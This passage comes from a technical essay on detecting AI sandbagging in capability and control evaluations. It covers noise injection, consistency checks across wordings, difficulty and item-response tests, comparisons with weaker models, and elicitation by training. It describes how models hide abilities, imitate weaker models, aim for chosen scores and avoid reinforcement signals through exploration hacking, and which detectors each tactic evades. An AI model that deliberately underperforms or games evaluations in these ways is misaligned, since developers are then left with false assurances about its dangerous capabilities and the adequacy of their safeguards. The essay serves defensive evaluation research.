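The simplest remedy is for the team to save the noise that produced the best score, apply it to the model again and run 100 new attempts. If the true rate is still 5%, there is less than a 3% chance of 10 or more successes. If the noise really raised the rate to 12%, the chance is about 77%. Gan and Isola similarly choose their noised versions on 200 problems and score them on others. The team should also rerun the unaltered model, in case its first score was low by chance.

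A team could instead draw fresh noise at the strength that worked best. This would show whether noise of that strength tends to help, but a failure would be hard to interpret, since only some draws may disrupt the sandbagging. It is better to retest the best-performing version first.

Another check is to run the unaltered model the same number of times. If the best of its 500 runs also has about 13 successes, the noise has not improved the best result. This check doubles the number of runs, although a simulation can replace most of the extra ones if the team knows how much scores vary within each scenario.

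The team could also test fewer versions more thoroughly. Testing 10 noised versions with 5,000 attempts each would still take 50,000 attempts in total, but luck alone would give a ratio of only about 1.1. However, the team would have fewer chances to find noise that works. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, a single sweep of 100 versions had an 82% chance on average of beating every ratio they had seen from the same model when it was not sandbagging. For Llama-3-8B, the chance was 61%. When they held the strength of the noise fixed, the best scores kept rising with more draws, up to 100.

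A gain that recurs on retesting is useful even if nobody can explain it, because the developer can test the safeguards against the noised version. A confirmed rate of 12% also replaces 5% as the lower bound on what the model can do.

### Long tasks and their cost

Noise may be least useful on the attacks that matter most, because small errors add up over a long task. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an honest attempt gets each step right 99% of the time. The attack then succeeds 61% of the time (0.99^50). If noise lowers the rate for each step to 97%, which would hardly show on a test of single questions, the attack succeeds only 22% of the time. A model that had been holding itself to 25% would therefore score lower with noise, even if the noise had completely stopped it from sandbagging, and the team could easily take the lower score as a sign that the model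 had been honest. This example is pessimistic, since real agents can recover from some mistakes.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that harder tests may depend on more fragile behaviour and show a weaker effect. Taylor and colleagues tested models that used tools on two tasks with several steps, tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag exercises. They still detected an effect, but it was noisier than on simple questions. Neither task had a defender trying to catch the model, and noise may make a model's attacks clumsier and easier for a monitor to notice.

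Cost is a further obstacle. Tice and colleagues estimate that all their experiments cost about $2,600 in computing time, mostly for models with 14 billion parameters or fewer on short questions. AISI reported a cost of $10 per run for long cyber tasks. At that price, testing 500 noised versions with 100 attempts each would cost $500,000 for one task. A team could screen 20 versions with 100 attempts each and retest the best with 300 more for $23,000, but that search would be far narrower than those in the experiments where the method worked well.

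## Checks for consistency across wordings and difficulty levels

Comparing a model's answers with one another is easier than adding noise, which requires access to the weights and many runs. A model that is trying its best should struggle with the same questions however a tester words them, and it should fail hard tasks more often than easy ones. A sandbagging model has to fake that pattern and may not do so consistently.

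### The same question in several wordings

In *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026), an ICML machine-learning conference paper, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues proposed a test called cross-context consistency, or C³. They compare a sandbagging model to an employee who works badly on purpose to avoid extra responsibilities. An employee who really is struggling has trouble with the same things every time, while one who is pretending has to decide each time where to hold back, and does so inconsistently.

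To apply C³, a tester asks a question in several wordings and turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If *u* and *v* are the embeddings of two answers, the cosine distance between them is

1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The tester then averages the distances. If three answers lie 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35 apart, the average is 0.20. A high average suggests that the model is holding back. The method needs no answer key, no weight access and no examples of sandbagging to learn from, though someone still has to decide how high is too high.

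Lin and colleagues tested C³ on models instructed or fine-tuned to sandbag, including in some more naturalistic set-ups. It still gave a signal where other black-box methods, which use only a model's outputs, failed. Their companion study, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, reports that C³ caught 67% of sandbagging cases at a false-positive rate of 5%.

The companion study also shows that a poor detector can look good in testing. A lie detector trained on embeddings of deceptive and honest text had a recall of 89% when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when both kinds of answer came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model was writing, and it could separate two models even when both were honest. In a control evaluation the suspect answers all come from one model, so 2% is the relevant figure. Lin and colleagues found a similar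 flaw in asking a trusted model to rate answers for suspicion. Its ratings partly tracked whether an answer was wrong (*r* = −0.66), so they may also flag an honest model that lacks the ability.

### How much a flag is worth

A detector with 67% recall and a 5% false-positive rate could still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. If 20 of every 1,000 cases are sandbagging, the detector catches about 13 of them but also flags 49 of the 980 honest cases, so about 21% of its flags are correct.

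| Share of cases that are sandbagging | Sandbagging cases flagged per 1,000 | Honest cases flagged per 1,000 | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | 49 | 21% |
| 10% | 67 | 45 | 60% |
| 50% | 335 | 25 | 93% |

Nobody knows the true share of cases that involve sandbagging, which may be well under 2% for current models. A clean result is also less reassuring when sandbagging is common. If half of all cases involve sandbagging, a case that passes the check still has a 26% chance of being one of them.

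If the errors were independent, a second flag on a different set of questions would raise the probability of sandbagging from 2% to 79%, because each flag multiplies the odds by 67/5, or 13.4. But an honest model that is sensitive to wording will probably be flagged both times, so it makes more sense to treat the first flag as a reason to try a different kind of test.

### Whether honest failure is consistent

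C³ assumes that a model which lacks an ability fails in a stable way. Research unrelated to sandbagging provides evidence against this. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) argue that a model's answers are more stable on facts it knows well than on facts it knows poorly. They placed irrelevant sentences in front of questions, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and measured how far the answers shifted. Across six benchmarks, the more an answer shifted, the less likely it was to be correct.

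They also call this measure cross-contextual consistency. The shared name is unfortunate because Wu and colleagues treat varying answers as a sign of ignorance, whereas Lin and colleagues treat them as a sign that the model knows more than it shows.

Both can be right if sandbagging makes answers vary even more than ignorance does. How much more they could vary seems to depend on the subject. Wu and colleagues also tested consistency across paraphrases, which is closer to what C³ measures. The chance that a correct answer scored as more consistent than a wrong one was 84% for simple arithmetic problems but only 55% for high-school statistics (50% would mean no relationship). On one cluster of statistics questions, models gave stable wrong answers, apparently because they shared a misconception. C³ could therefore flag honest mistakes in arithmetic as sandbagging but would often not flag those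 in statistics, so a cut-off set on one subject may not suit another.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that a model's overall accuracy can look stable while extra context changes its answers to particular questions in both directions. The affected questions differ from model to model, so a team cannot identify the unstable ones by testing another model and needs a baseline from the suspect model itself. The team could ask it about events after its training, where its ignorance is real, and see how much its answers vary. This would work only if the model guesses, because a model that always replies that it doesn't know will look very consistent.

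### Formal questions and casual ones

A tester can also use two wordings, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't. In one experiment, a researcher rewrote biosecurity questions from a public benchmark in two styles, one formal and one with the loose spelling and punctuation of a chat user. The researcher told three recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer wrongly if a question looked like a laboratory's test and correctly if it looked like a real user's. Accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal versions. Without the instruction, the style made hardly any difference to accuracy.

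This was close to the easiest possible case, because the instruction told the models to react to the same thing the researcher varied. A model that underperforms without being told to might respond to other signs of a test. The researcher had to drop multiple-choice answers, for instance, because in early trials they led the models to treat even casual questions as tests. Still, the comparison takes little effort, and a large gap between the two styles would be hard to explain as a lack of ability.

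### Scoring worse than a guesser

A model that is deliberately underperforming may also score reliably below chance, which requires knowing the correct answers in order to avoid them. Clinical psychologists treat such a score as strong evidence that someone is faking an impairment, but *Below-Chance Blindness* notes that it is rare even among people who are faking.

The same study tried the test on three small language models, which answered 2,000 questions in four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. When told to underperform like a much weaker model, none of them scored significantly below 10% in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. The Qwen and Phi models largely ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by choosing the fifth or sixth option, E or F, 58% of the time, whether or not that option was correct.

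The models were not always limited by ability. Qwen could avoid correct answers, since it scored 2.4% on economics when told to choose the least likely answer. A model that sandbags for its own reasons would have little cause to score this low, because a score below chance is implausible for an honest model of any ability.

Llama's habit of favouring certain positions suggests a different test. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options to see whether the preference followed the letter or the content. Option E drew 51% of the answers before the rotation and 50% after it. When the correct answer landed on E, the model that was supposed to be failing got 72% right, compared with 38% overall when it was trying. Cacioli proposes measuring how evenly the answers are spread with the normalised entropy,

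−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log 10,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers at position *i*. It equals 1 when all ten positions are equally common and 0 when the model always picks the same one. The instruction to sandbag lowered it from 0.97 to 0.68.

These figures come from one small model under one explicit instruction, and the false-positive rate is unknown. A more skilful model would presumably spread its wrong answers across answer positions. But in a third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), instructions that called for a cleverer strategy made small models concentrate their answers instead. When told to work out the correct answer and then avoid it, Llama-3-8B put 99.9% of its answers at a single position, the same one it chose when the prompt contained no question. Two steps may have been too much for a model of that size,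 so this result is poor evidence about what a frontier model would do.

### Failing easy tasks

The difficulty check compares a model's failure rates on easy, medium and hard tasks. Suppose a model working at full ability would score 95% on easy tasks, 85% on medium ones and 70% on hard ones. To look half as capable, it deliberately fails a random half of the tasks, which lowers its scores to about 48%, 43% and 35%. An honest weaker model could have the same average score, but it would succeed more often on the easy tasks and less often on the hard ones.

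| Difficulty | Full ability | Fails half of the tasks at random | Honest weaker model | Fails nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 48% | 75% | 2% |
| Medium | 85% | 43% | 40% | 1% |
| Hard | 70% | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 83% | 42% | 42% | 1% |

With 40 tasks at each level, the careless sandbagger passes about 19 of the easy ones. The honest weaker model would score that low less than once in 5,000 tries. With only five easy tasks, the honest model would pass two or fewer about 10% of the time, so a score that low would be only weak evidence of sandbagging.

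The careless sandbagger's accuracy falls from 48% to 35% as the tasks get harder, which is less than it would fall for a model doing its best. A tester who checks only whether accuracy declines will miss the sandbagging, so the check depends on knowing how steep the decline should be.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates this from the results of many test-takers. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which sets how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. The chance of success is

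1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

If two questions both have discrimination *a* = 1.5, a model with ability θ = 0 has a 95% chance of correctly answering the easy one (*b* = −2) and a 5% chance on the hard one (*b* = 2). It would fail the easy question and pass the hard one only about once in 400 tries, and repeated results like this are improbable at any value of θ.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to the results of up to 192 language models and used it to flag improbable patterns. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the check caught at least 80% of cases in which a model changed its behaviour only on one category of request or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and instructed the models to be as cautious as possible under evaluation. The models were therefore faking good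 behaviour rather than hiding an ability, so the result may not carry over to deliberate underperformance.

A model that underperforms on every question can escape this check, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues look for it by comparing its estimated ability with earlier estimates. Without earlier estimates, a model that deliberately fails nearly everything looks like a very weak one. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sandbag by failing at every difficulty level. A difficulty check gave it a suspicion score of 0.000, perhaps because it looked weak in this way. A tester who had seen the same model do similar work well would notice the drop without a detector.

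Imitation is harder to detect. If the sandbagger in the example reproduces the weaker model's 75%, 40% and 10%, the check will miss it. *AI Sandbagging* (2025) had only mediocre success in training a model to imitate a weaker one, but Taylor and colleagues' red team later did it well enough to avoid black-box detection. Even a crude imitation may keep some of the expected difficulty pattern. When Cacioli told two Llama models to imitate a less capable model, they still did worse on the questions they had got wrong when honest. The relationship was weaker than under a vague instruction to underperform, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.29 instead of about −0.57. The models were detectable from the position of their answers, because they put 53% and 72% of their answers on a single option.

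### Rewording an attack task

Researchers developed these checks mainly on questions, so we can only infer what they would show on attack tasks. Rewording an attack task is more likely to change the right response than rewording a chemistry question, because the choice of attack depends on details of the scenario, such as which actions the monitor sees. If a paraphrase changes "reviews every action" to "reviews the agent's actions", a model might reasonably conclude that some actions go unreviewed and choose another attack. Wu and colleagues warn that paraphrases written by AI models can change the meaning of ordinary questions too.

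The safest changes are those that should not matter to any attacker, such as renaming files and companies or reordering the background paragraphs. The eliciting team can check a rewording by running the same finished attack in both versions of the scenario. If its success rate differs, the rewording has changed the task.

The tone of a request can affect how well a model performs, even when the task is the same. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* describes paraphrasing requests for medical advice so that the user seemed evil. The advice scored lower than it did with control paraphrases, even after the experimenters excluded refusals and answers that dwelt on ethics. A model might likewise write worse attacks when the scenario sounds more harmful. The team would still want the stronger attack, but the drop in quality would not show that the model was trying to mislead anyone about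 its abilities.

The casual style that worked for biosecurity questions would help less here, because an instruction to play a hostile AI suggests a test even when worded casually. The team could instead vary how much the prompt reveals about the consequences of the result, for example by mentioning in one version that a strong attack will delay deployment.

### Comparing two plans

An honest model may well answer two wordings of a scenario with two good plans that have little in common. The plans' embeddings would be far apart, so C³ would treat the difference as a sign of sandbagging. A sandbagging model that gives the same weak plan every time would look consistent. C³ allows other measures of distance, so the team could compare the plans' effectiveness instead of their content.

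Telling a real difference between wordings from luck takes many runs. If a model's true success rate is 10% and the team runs each wording 50 times, the standard error of each result is about 4 percentage points. With eight wordings, luck alone would put the best about 12 points above the worst, so scores of 4% and 16% would be unremarkable. If a wording still scores higher in fresh runs, the team has found a better attack.

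The team could also examine why each plan fails. An honest model with a gap in its knowledge should keep making the same kind of mistake, such as misjudging what the monitor will notice. A model that predicts the monitor's reaction in one version of the task but fails to account for it in the next is more suspicious. But capable agents also make careless mistakes, and someone would have to measure how often they do before this inconsistency could be treated as strong evidence.

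When instructed to sandbag, Llama favoured the same few answer positions overall, even after Cacioli rotated the options. Attack tasks have no answer positions, but the equivalent may be a model giving the same generic attack in ten quite different scenarios. Such a model may be doing little reasoning about any of them. Poor elicitation could have the same effect, so a team that sees this should first try a better prompt.

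### Who decides which attacks are hard

The difficulty check requires a ranking of the tasks by difficulty. Experts can provide one, but a model may find easy what people find hard. Item response theory can instead estimate difficulty from other models' results, but this method needs many models and many scored tasks, and a control evaluation may have only a handful of scenarios. If the model under test is the most capable so far, the other models may have failed all the tasks that would be informative about it.

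In some cases the team can design the tasks so that their difficulty ranking doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the team raises the threshold and changes nothing else, the monitor catches only some of what it caught before and nothing new, so every attack that used to succeed still does, and the task becomes easier.

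The team would then tell the model about the new threshold and ask for new attacks. An honest attacker that succeeded 10% of the time might now reach 40%. A sandbagging model that aims for a fixed rate would have to write weaker attacks to stay near 10%. *AI Sandbagging* showed that models can aim for a particular score on a set of test questions, though hitting a target rate here would also require predicting which attacks the monitor will catch. With 100 runs at each threshold, the team could easily tell 10% from 40%. A rate that stayed near 10% would not be conclusive evidence of sandbagging, because an honest model that is told the monitor is more lenient might try bolder attacks and get caught just as often.

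## Comparisons with weaker models

A team can compare a model's results with those of a weaker model, preferably a trusted one. The stronger model may be holding back if it scores lower on a task, or if it scores higher overall but fails many items that the weaker model solves.

Both inferences depend on knowing which model is stronger, and size is a poor guide to that. In AISI's auditing game, the investigators wrongly flagged an honest model that was only a copy of their reference model, padded to a larger size.

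### Testing a difference item by item

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 coding problems. The supposedly stronger model solves 58 and the weaker one solves 72.

| | Weaker model solves | Weaker model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model solves | 48 | 10 |
| Stronger model fails | 24 | 18 |

McNemar's test ignores the 66 problems on which the models had the same result and looks only at the other 34. If the models were equally good, each of those 34 would be equally likely to favour either one. Where *b* is the number that only the weaker model solved and *c* is the number that only the stronger one solved, the test statistic is

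(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (24 − 10)² / 34 ≈ 5.8.

An exact calculation gives *p* = 0.024, so two equally good models would produce a split this uneven about once in 40 tries. The size of the gap alone does not determine significance. A 10-point gap is significant if it comes from 12 problems against 2 (*p* = 0.013) but not from 30 against 20 (*p* = 0.20).

A significant result still does not establish intent. The weaker model may have trained on similar problems, or the prompt may have suited it better. When Taylor and colleagues had models play tic-tac-toe against an optimal player, their small reference model scored 97%, well above larger models such as Mistral Large. Anyone who treated that gap as a sign of sandbagging would have suspected honest models. Training a classifier on the two models' answers would not help much, since it might learn only to tell which model wrote each answer,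 as the lie detector in the previous section did.

Taylor and colleagues also used McNemar's test to check their model organisms. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher with its password than without it, with *p* below 0.05 on 100 samples. Only the password changed between those two tests. When the comparison is between two models, their scores can differ because of training, size or willingness to help, and McNemar's test cannot separate these causes.

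### Failing what a weaker model can do

Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the stronger model solves 70 and the weaker one solves 50, including 15 that the stronger model fails. McNemar's test would favour the stronger model by 35 problems to 15, and the stronger model's score would look normal. But a model that could solve all 100 problems and deliberately failed a random 30 would produce this result on average.

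How suspicious the 15 failures are depends on how often an honest stronger model should solve problems that the weaker one can. If it would solve each of them 90% of the time, the chance of 15 or more failures is below 1 in 10,000. At 80%, the chance is about 6%. The team can estimate this rate by comparing pairs of models it has no reason to suspect.

### Predicting the score from general ability

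A team can predict what a new model should score from the results of many earlier models, rather than relying on one weaker model. This works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

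Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predict a benchmark score from a measure of general ability *z* with an S-shaped curve,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*az* + *c*))),

where *a* and *c* come from fitting the curve to earlier models. They tested several choices of *z* by fitting the curve to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best was a weighted combination of the model's scores on other benchmarks, with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points.

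A new attack task may have no earlier scores to base a prediction on. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether a language model could predict a score from only a written description of the test. The best predictor was off by almost 15 points on average.

The last column below shows how far a score must fall below the forecast before a team could flag it with a 5% false-positive rate, assuming the forecasts are right on average and their errors are normally distributed.

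| Basis of the forecast | Typical error (points) | Shortfall needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on other benchmarks | 6.8 | 11 |
| Users' ratings in head-to-head comparisons | 8.0 | 13 |
| Training compute | 10.2 | 17 |
| Release date | 14.6 | 24 |
| Written description of the test | 14.7 (mean absolute error) | 30 |

On the best of these measures, a model with an expected score of 60% could deliberately score 10 points lower without standing out. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found errors of a similar size on benchmarks of professional and agentic work. An average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If scores on such a benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error would be about 9 points.

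Forecasts for the most capable models are less reliable. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the best scores of later models from release dates or training compute, typical errors ranged from 8 to 20 points, depending on the method. They also forecast that the best models would score 55% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, by January 2026, or 66% with strong elicitation. *Section 3*, an independent summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for a later model, gives a score of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was available by that date. The comparison is rough because Anthropic used 35 of the 40 exercises and a different set-up. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecast might be too low. Still, a model capable of 89% could have deliberately scored 66% and matched the forecast.

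A sandbagging model may also distort the forecast. If it underperforms only on dangerous tasks, its other scores will still be high and the shortfall should be visible. But if it underperforms on everything, a forecast based on its other scores will fall too, which can hide the shortfall. The model cannot change its release date or training compute by underperforming, but forecasts based on those are cruder.

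### Aiming for a chosen score

In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned models to underperform selectively. They were more successful at getting models to aim for a chosen score than at training one to imitate a specific weaker model.

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model whose score they had lowered to a chosen level would also fail the way a truly weaker model does. Their test, CapLadder, has 1,985 items covering mathematics, code, multiple-choice reasoning and tool use.

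Prompting gave poor control over the model's score. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 5 still scored 98% when told to get about 60% right. When told to aim for 40% it scored 22%, and when told to aim for 20% it scored about 1%, far below chance. This is possibly because the model saw each question separately and could not keep count. Attack evaluations usually start each run afresh too, but there a model could choose an attack that it expects to work only rarely.

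Training gave much better control. Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a smaller model's answers, using a method that let them adjust the strength of the effect. When they aimed for 71% and 53% on questions they had not used to set the strength, the model scored 72% and 56%. A setting they had chosen for these questions missed the intended level by an average of 14 points on two public benchmarks. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a model for scoring near a chosen target, but its score barely moved, which suggests that a model may not easily discover precise underperformance in training.

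Even when the overall scores nearly matched, the throttled model (the one with the lowered score) failed different multiple-choice questions from the smaller model.

| Difficulty | Original model | Throttled model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 78% | 83% |
| Medium | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| Hard | 62% | 41% | 15% |
| All questions | 89% | 75% | 73% |

The 41% on hard questions is a sign of ability that the overall score doesn't reflect. The throttled model also chose option D 46% of the time, while the smaller model chose no option more than 28% of the time. But when two annotators sorted the models' mistakes into broad categories, such as faulty method or miscalculation, they found almost the same mix in both.

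On tool-use tests, where the model had to name the right tool and fill in its inputs, the throttled model's errors closely resembled the smaller model's, both in kind and in the difficulty of the items missed. Attack tasks are more like these tests than like multiple-choice questions, because an agent works through tools and has no lettered options to favour. The result comes from one family of small models and short test items, so it may not hold for a long attack, but it weakens the case for relying on telltale mistakes to detect deliberate underperformance.

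The comparison fails if a model imitates the reference closely enough. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained sandbagging versions of Llama-3.3-70B to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, the investigators' trusted reference. If the imitation is good, the two models' scores match and they fail on mostly the same tasks, so McNemar's test has little to detect. A second reference from another model family could reveal a shortfall, but only if it is better at the task than the model being imitated. The investigators could also look for an unusually close match with the reference, though an honest model trained on similar data might show one too.

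### Choosing a reference for an attack task

A weaker model may score higher than a stronger one on attack tasks because it refuses fewer of them. Suppose the stronger model refuses 40% of the tasks and succeeds in 20% of those it attempts, for an overall success rate of 12%. A weaker model that never refuses and succeeds 15% of the time would look like the better attacker. Comparing only attempted attacks would put the stronger model ahead, but it may have refused the hardest tasks, and any deliberately weak attempts would still lower its success rate.

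Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, dealt with refusals by removing the safety training from 22 models before comparing how well they could get other models to break their safety rules. Among these attackers, success rose steadily with general ability, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Scores on social-science questions predicted success better than scores on science and mathematics, so a team forecasting attack ability needs to consider which benchmarks are relevant.

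General ability may not predict skill at every kind of attack equally well, and some abilities may hardly exist in weaker models. According to the news report *Claude Opus 4.8 Tops The Intelligence Index Yet Mythos Dominates Hacking*, Opus 4.8 narrowly led a general index of released models. But in Anthropic's tests, it produced working exploits for the Firefox browser on 8.8% of targets, while the company's restricted Mythos model did so on 70.8%. Some of that gap could come from refusals. If a team used Opus 4.8 as the reference, Mythos could score 15% and look like an improvement while hiding most of its ability.

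The comparison also depends on the defender. Panfilov and colleagues found that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Suppose that against a weak monitor, a reference model succeeds 30% of the time and a stronger model could succeed 70% of the time. If a better monitor reduces the odds of success by the same factor for both, and the reference model drops to 2%, the stronger model could succeed 10% of the time. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 8, and with 50 runs each, a typical result of 5 successes against 1 would not be significant (*p* = 0.20). The team would do better to compare the models against the weak monitor as well, where a shortfall is easier to see.

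### Using the weaker model's attack

The team from the earlier example got three successes in fifty runs from its model. Suppose it gives a weaker model the same task against the same safeguards, and that model succeeds nine times in fifty runs. McNemar's test does not apply because the runs are not paired, but Fisher's exact test does, and it gives *p* = 0.12. This is weak evidence that the stronger model is the worse attacker, and even weaker evidence that it deliberately held back.

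The developer can use the result without settling that question. The weaker model's attack policy succeeded 18% of the time, and the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 10%, so safeguards that looked adequate at a 6% success rate need to be reassessed. The team should also expect the stronger model to be at least as capable, unless the weaker one has some specialised skill. The team can check this by giving the stronger model the successful plan and asking it to carry the plan out. If the model still fails, a lack of ideas cannot be the explanation, though poor elicitation could be.

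A weaker model can therefore raise the team's estimate of what the stronger one can do, but it cannot establish an upper limit. If the weaker model had also succeeded in three runs out of fifty, the team could not have told from the match whether 6% was the stronger model's best or the level it had chosen to imitate.

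## Training the model to do better and reading the gain

A team can train the model to do better instead of comparing it with a weaker one. The team gives the model a few examples of good work, or rewards its better attempts, and then repeats the test. A few examples should not be enough to teach a difficult skill, so a sudden large gain suggests that the model already had the skill and wasn't using it.

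Suppose the team whose model succeeded in 3 of 50 runs trains it on ten attacks written by experts, and it then succeeds in 20 of 50. The 95% Wilson interval is now 28% to 54%, so the developer needs safeguards that hold against a much stronger attack, whatever caused the gain. Before concluding that the model had been sandbagging, the team has to rule out that the examples taught it something new. It also has to rule out that they showed the model how to use its tools, which would mean the first score was low because of under-elicitation.

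### Unlocking password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built password-locked models to find out when training recovers an ability that prompting does not reveal. They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. Without the password, the models imitated the far weaker Pythia-1B on most tasks. The researchers then tried to recover the models' full performance through training, without using the password.

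On tasks that required a long answer, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model little to learn from. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them well short of their full ability, no matter how many the researchers used. A team that trains on mediocre attacks could therefore see its model improve and still underestimate what it can do.

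Training on one subject or difficulty level usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. But training on a kind of task that the researchers had never locked was not very effective. This is discouraging for a team that has no attack demonstrations and hopes to train on harmless tasks instead.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks, but did worse on mathematics, where a model imitating Pythia-1B produced few good solutions to reward. It failed completely with models locked to produce random text.

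These locks may have been unusually easy to undo because the researchers added them at the end of training. In a toy experiment, small models that had learned from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals and training on demonstrations. Jang and colleagues report that the methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best.

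### Large gains in models that were not sandbagging

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that had not been trained to hold back and trained it on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. Training on one carefully chosen problem raised the model's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to as much as 73.6%, matching the result of training on 1,209 problems. The answer they rewarded for the sail problem was slightly wrong (12.8, when the true value is about 12.7). With some examples, much of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

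Two honest models with the same low score can also respond very differently to training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of an OLMo model that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems. When they rewarded correct answers, one checkpoint reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. A team that saw only the second result might easily suspect sandbagging.

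Mao and colleagues also rewarded answers at random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must have another source. In one experiment, they trained a later checkpoint on an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by meaningless text. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The result suggests that training helped the model use skills it already had, though the best of 32 runs exaggerates the typical effect.

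Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes a Qwen model that gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Most of the gain disappeared on newer problems. The model may have seen the benchmark in training, because it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60% of each.

The training method doesn't settle whether an ability is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour a model would not have produced itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour it already shows. The speed of improvement may be more informative. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model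 absorbs from *n* training examples with the sum

(ℓ₁ − *L*) + (ℓ₂ − *L*) + … + (ℓₙ − *L*),

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before training on it, and *L* is its loss on new examples once training has finished. The loss, here in bits, is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. The measure is each model's loss above 0.2 bits, summed over the examples. One model makes the whole improvement after two examples, so its total is 2 × 1.8, or 3.6 bits. The other improves steadily throughout, so its total is about 900 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, while the second probably had to learn it. The measure can mislead, however, because one example can reveal a simple rule, and learning the answer format also lowers the loss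 early. It also measures how well the model predicts the demonstrated answers, whereas a good attack may look nothing like the expert's.

The most useful check is probably to train an honest model of similar apparent ability on the same examples. If it improves as much as the suspect model, the gain is poor evidence of sandbagging. The team can also test whether the suspect model improves on attacks that need knowledge the examples don't contain. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests comparing gains across subjects. A much larger gain on safety research than on similar work would be suspicious, since a misaligned model has more reason to underperform on safety research.

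### When training never finds the reward

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries, so exploration hacking works if the model never tries its best actions.

GRPO, the method that Jang and colleagues used, takes a group of attempts at the same task and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attacks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful attack scores +2.65 and each failed one scores −0.38, so training makes the successful attack more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

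Suppose the model can carry out a weak attack that works 5% of the time and a strong one that works 60% of the time. Whether training moves the model toward the strong attack depends on how often the model tries it.

| How often the model tries the strong attack | Expected tries in 10,000 attempts | Chance of at least one try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
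| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

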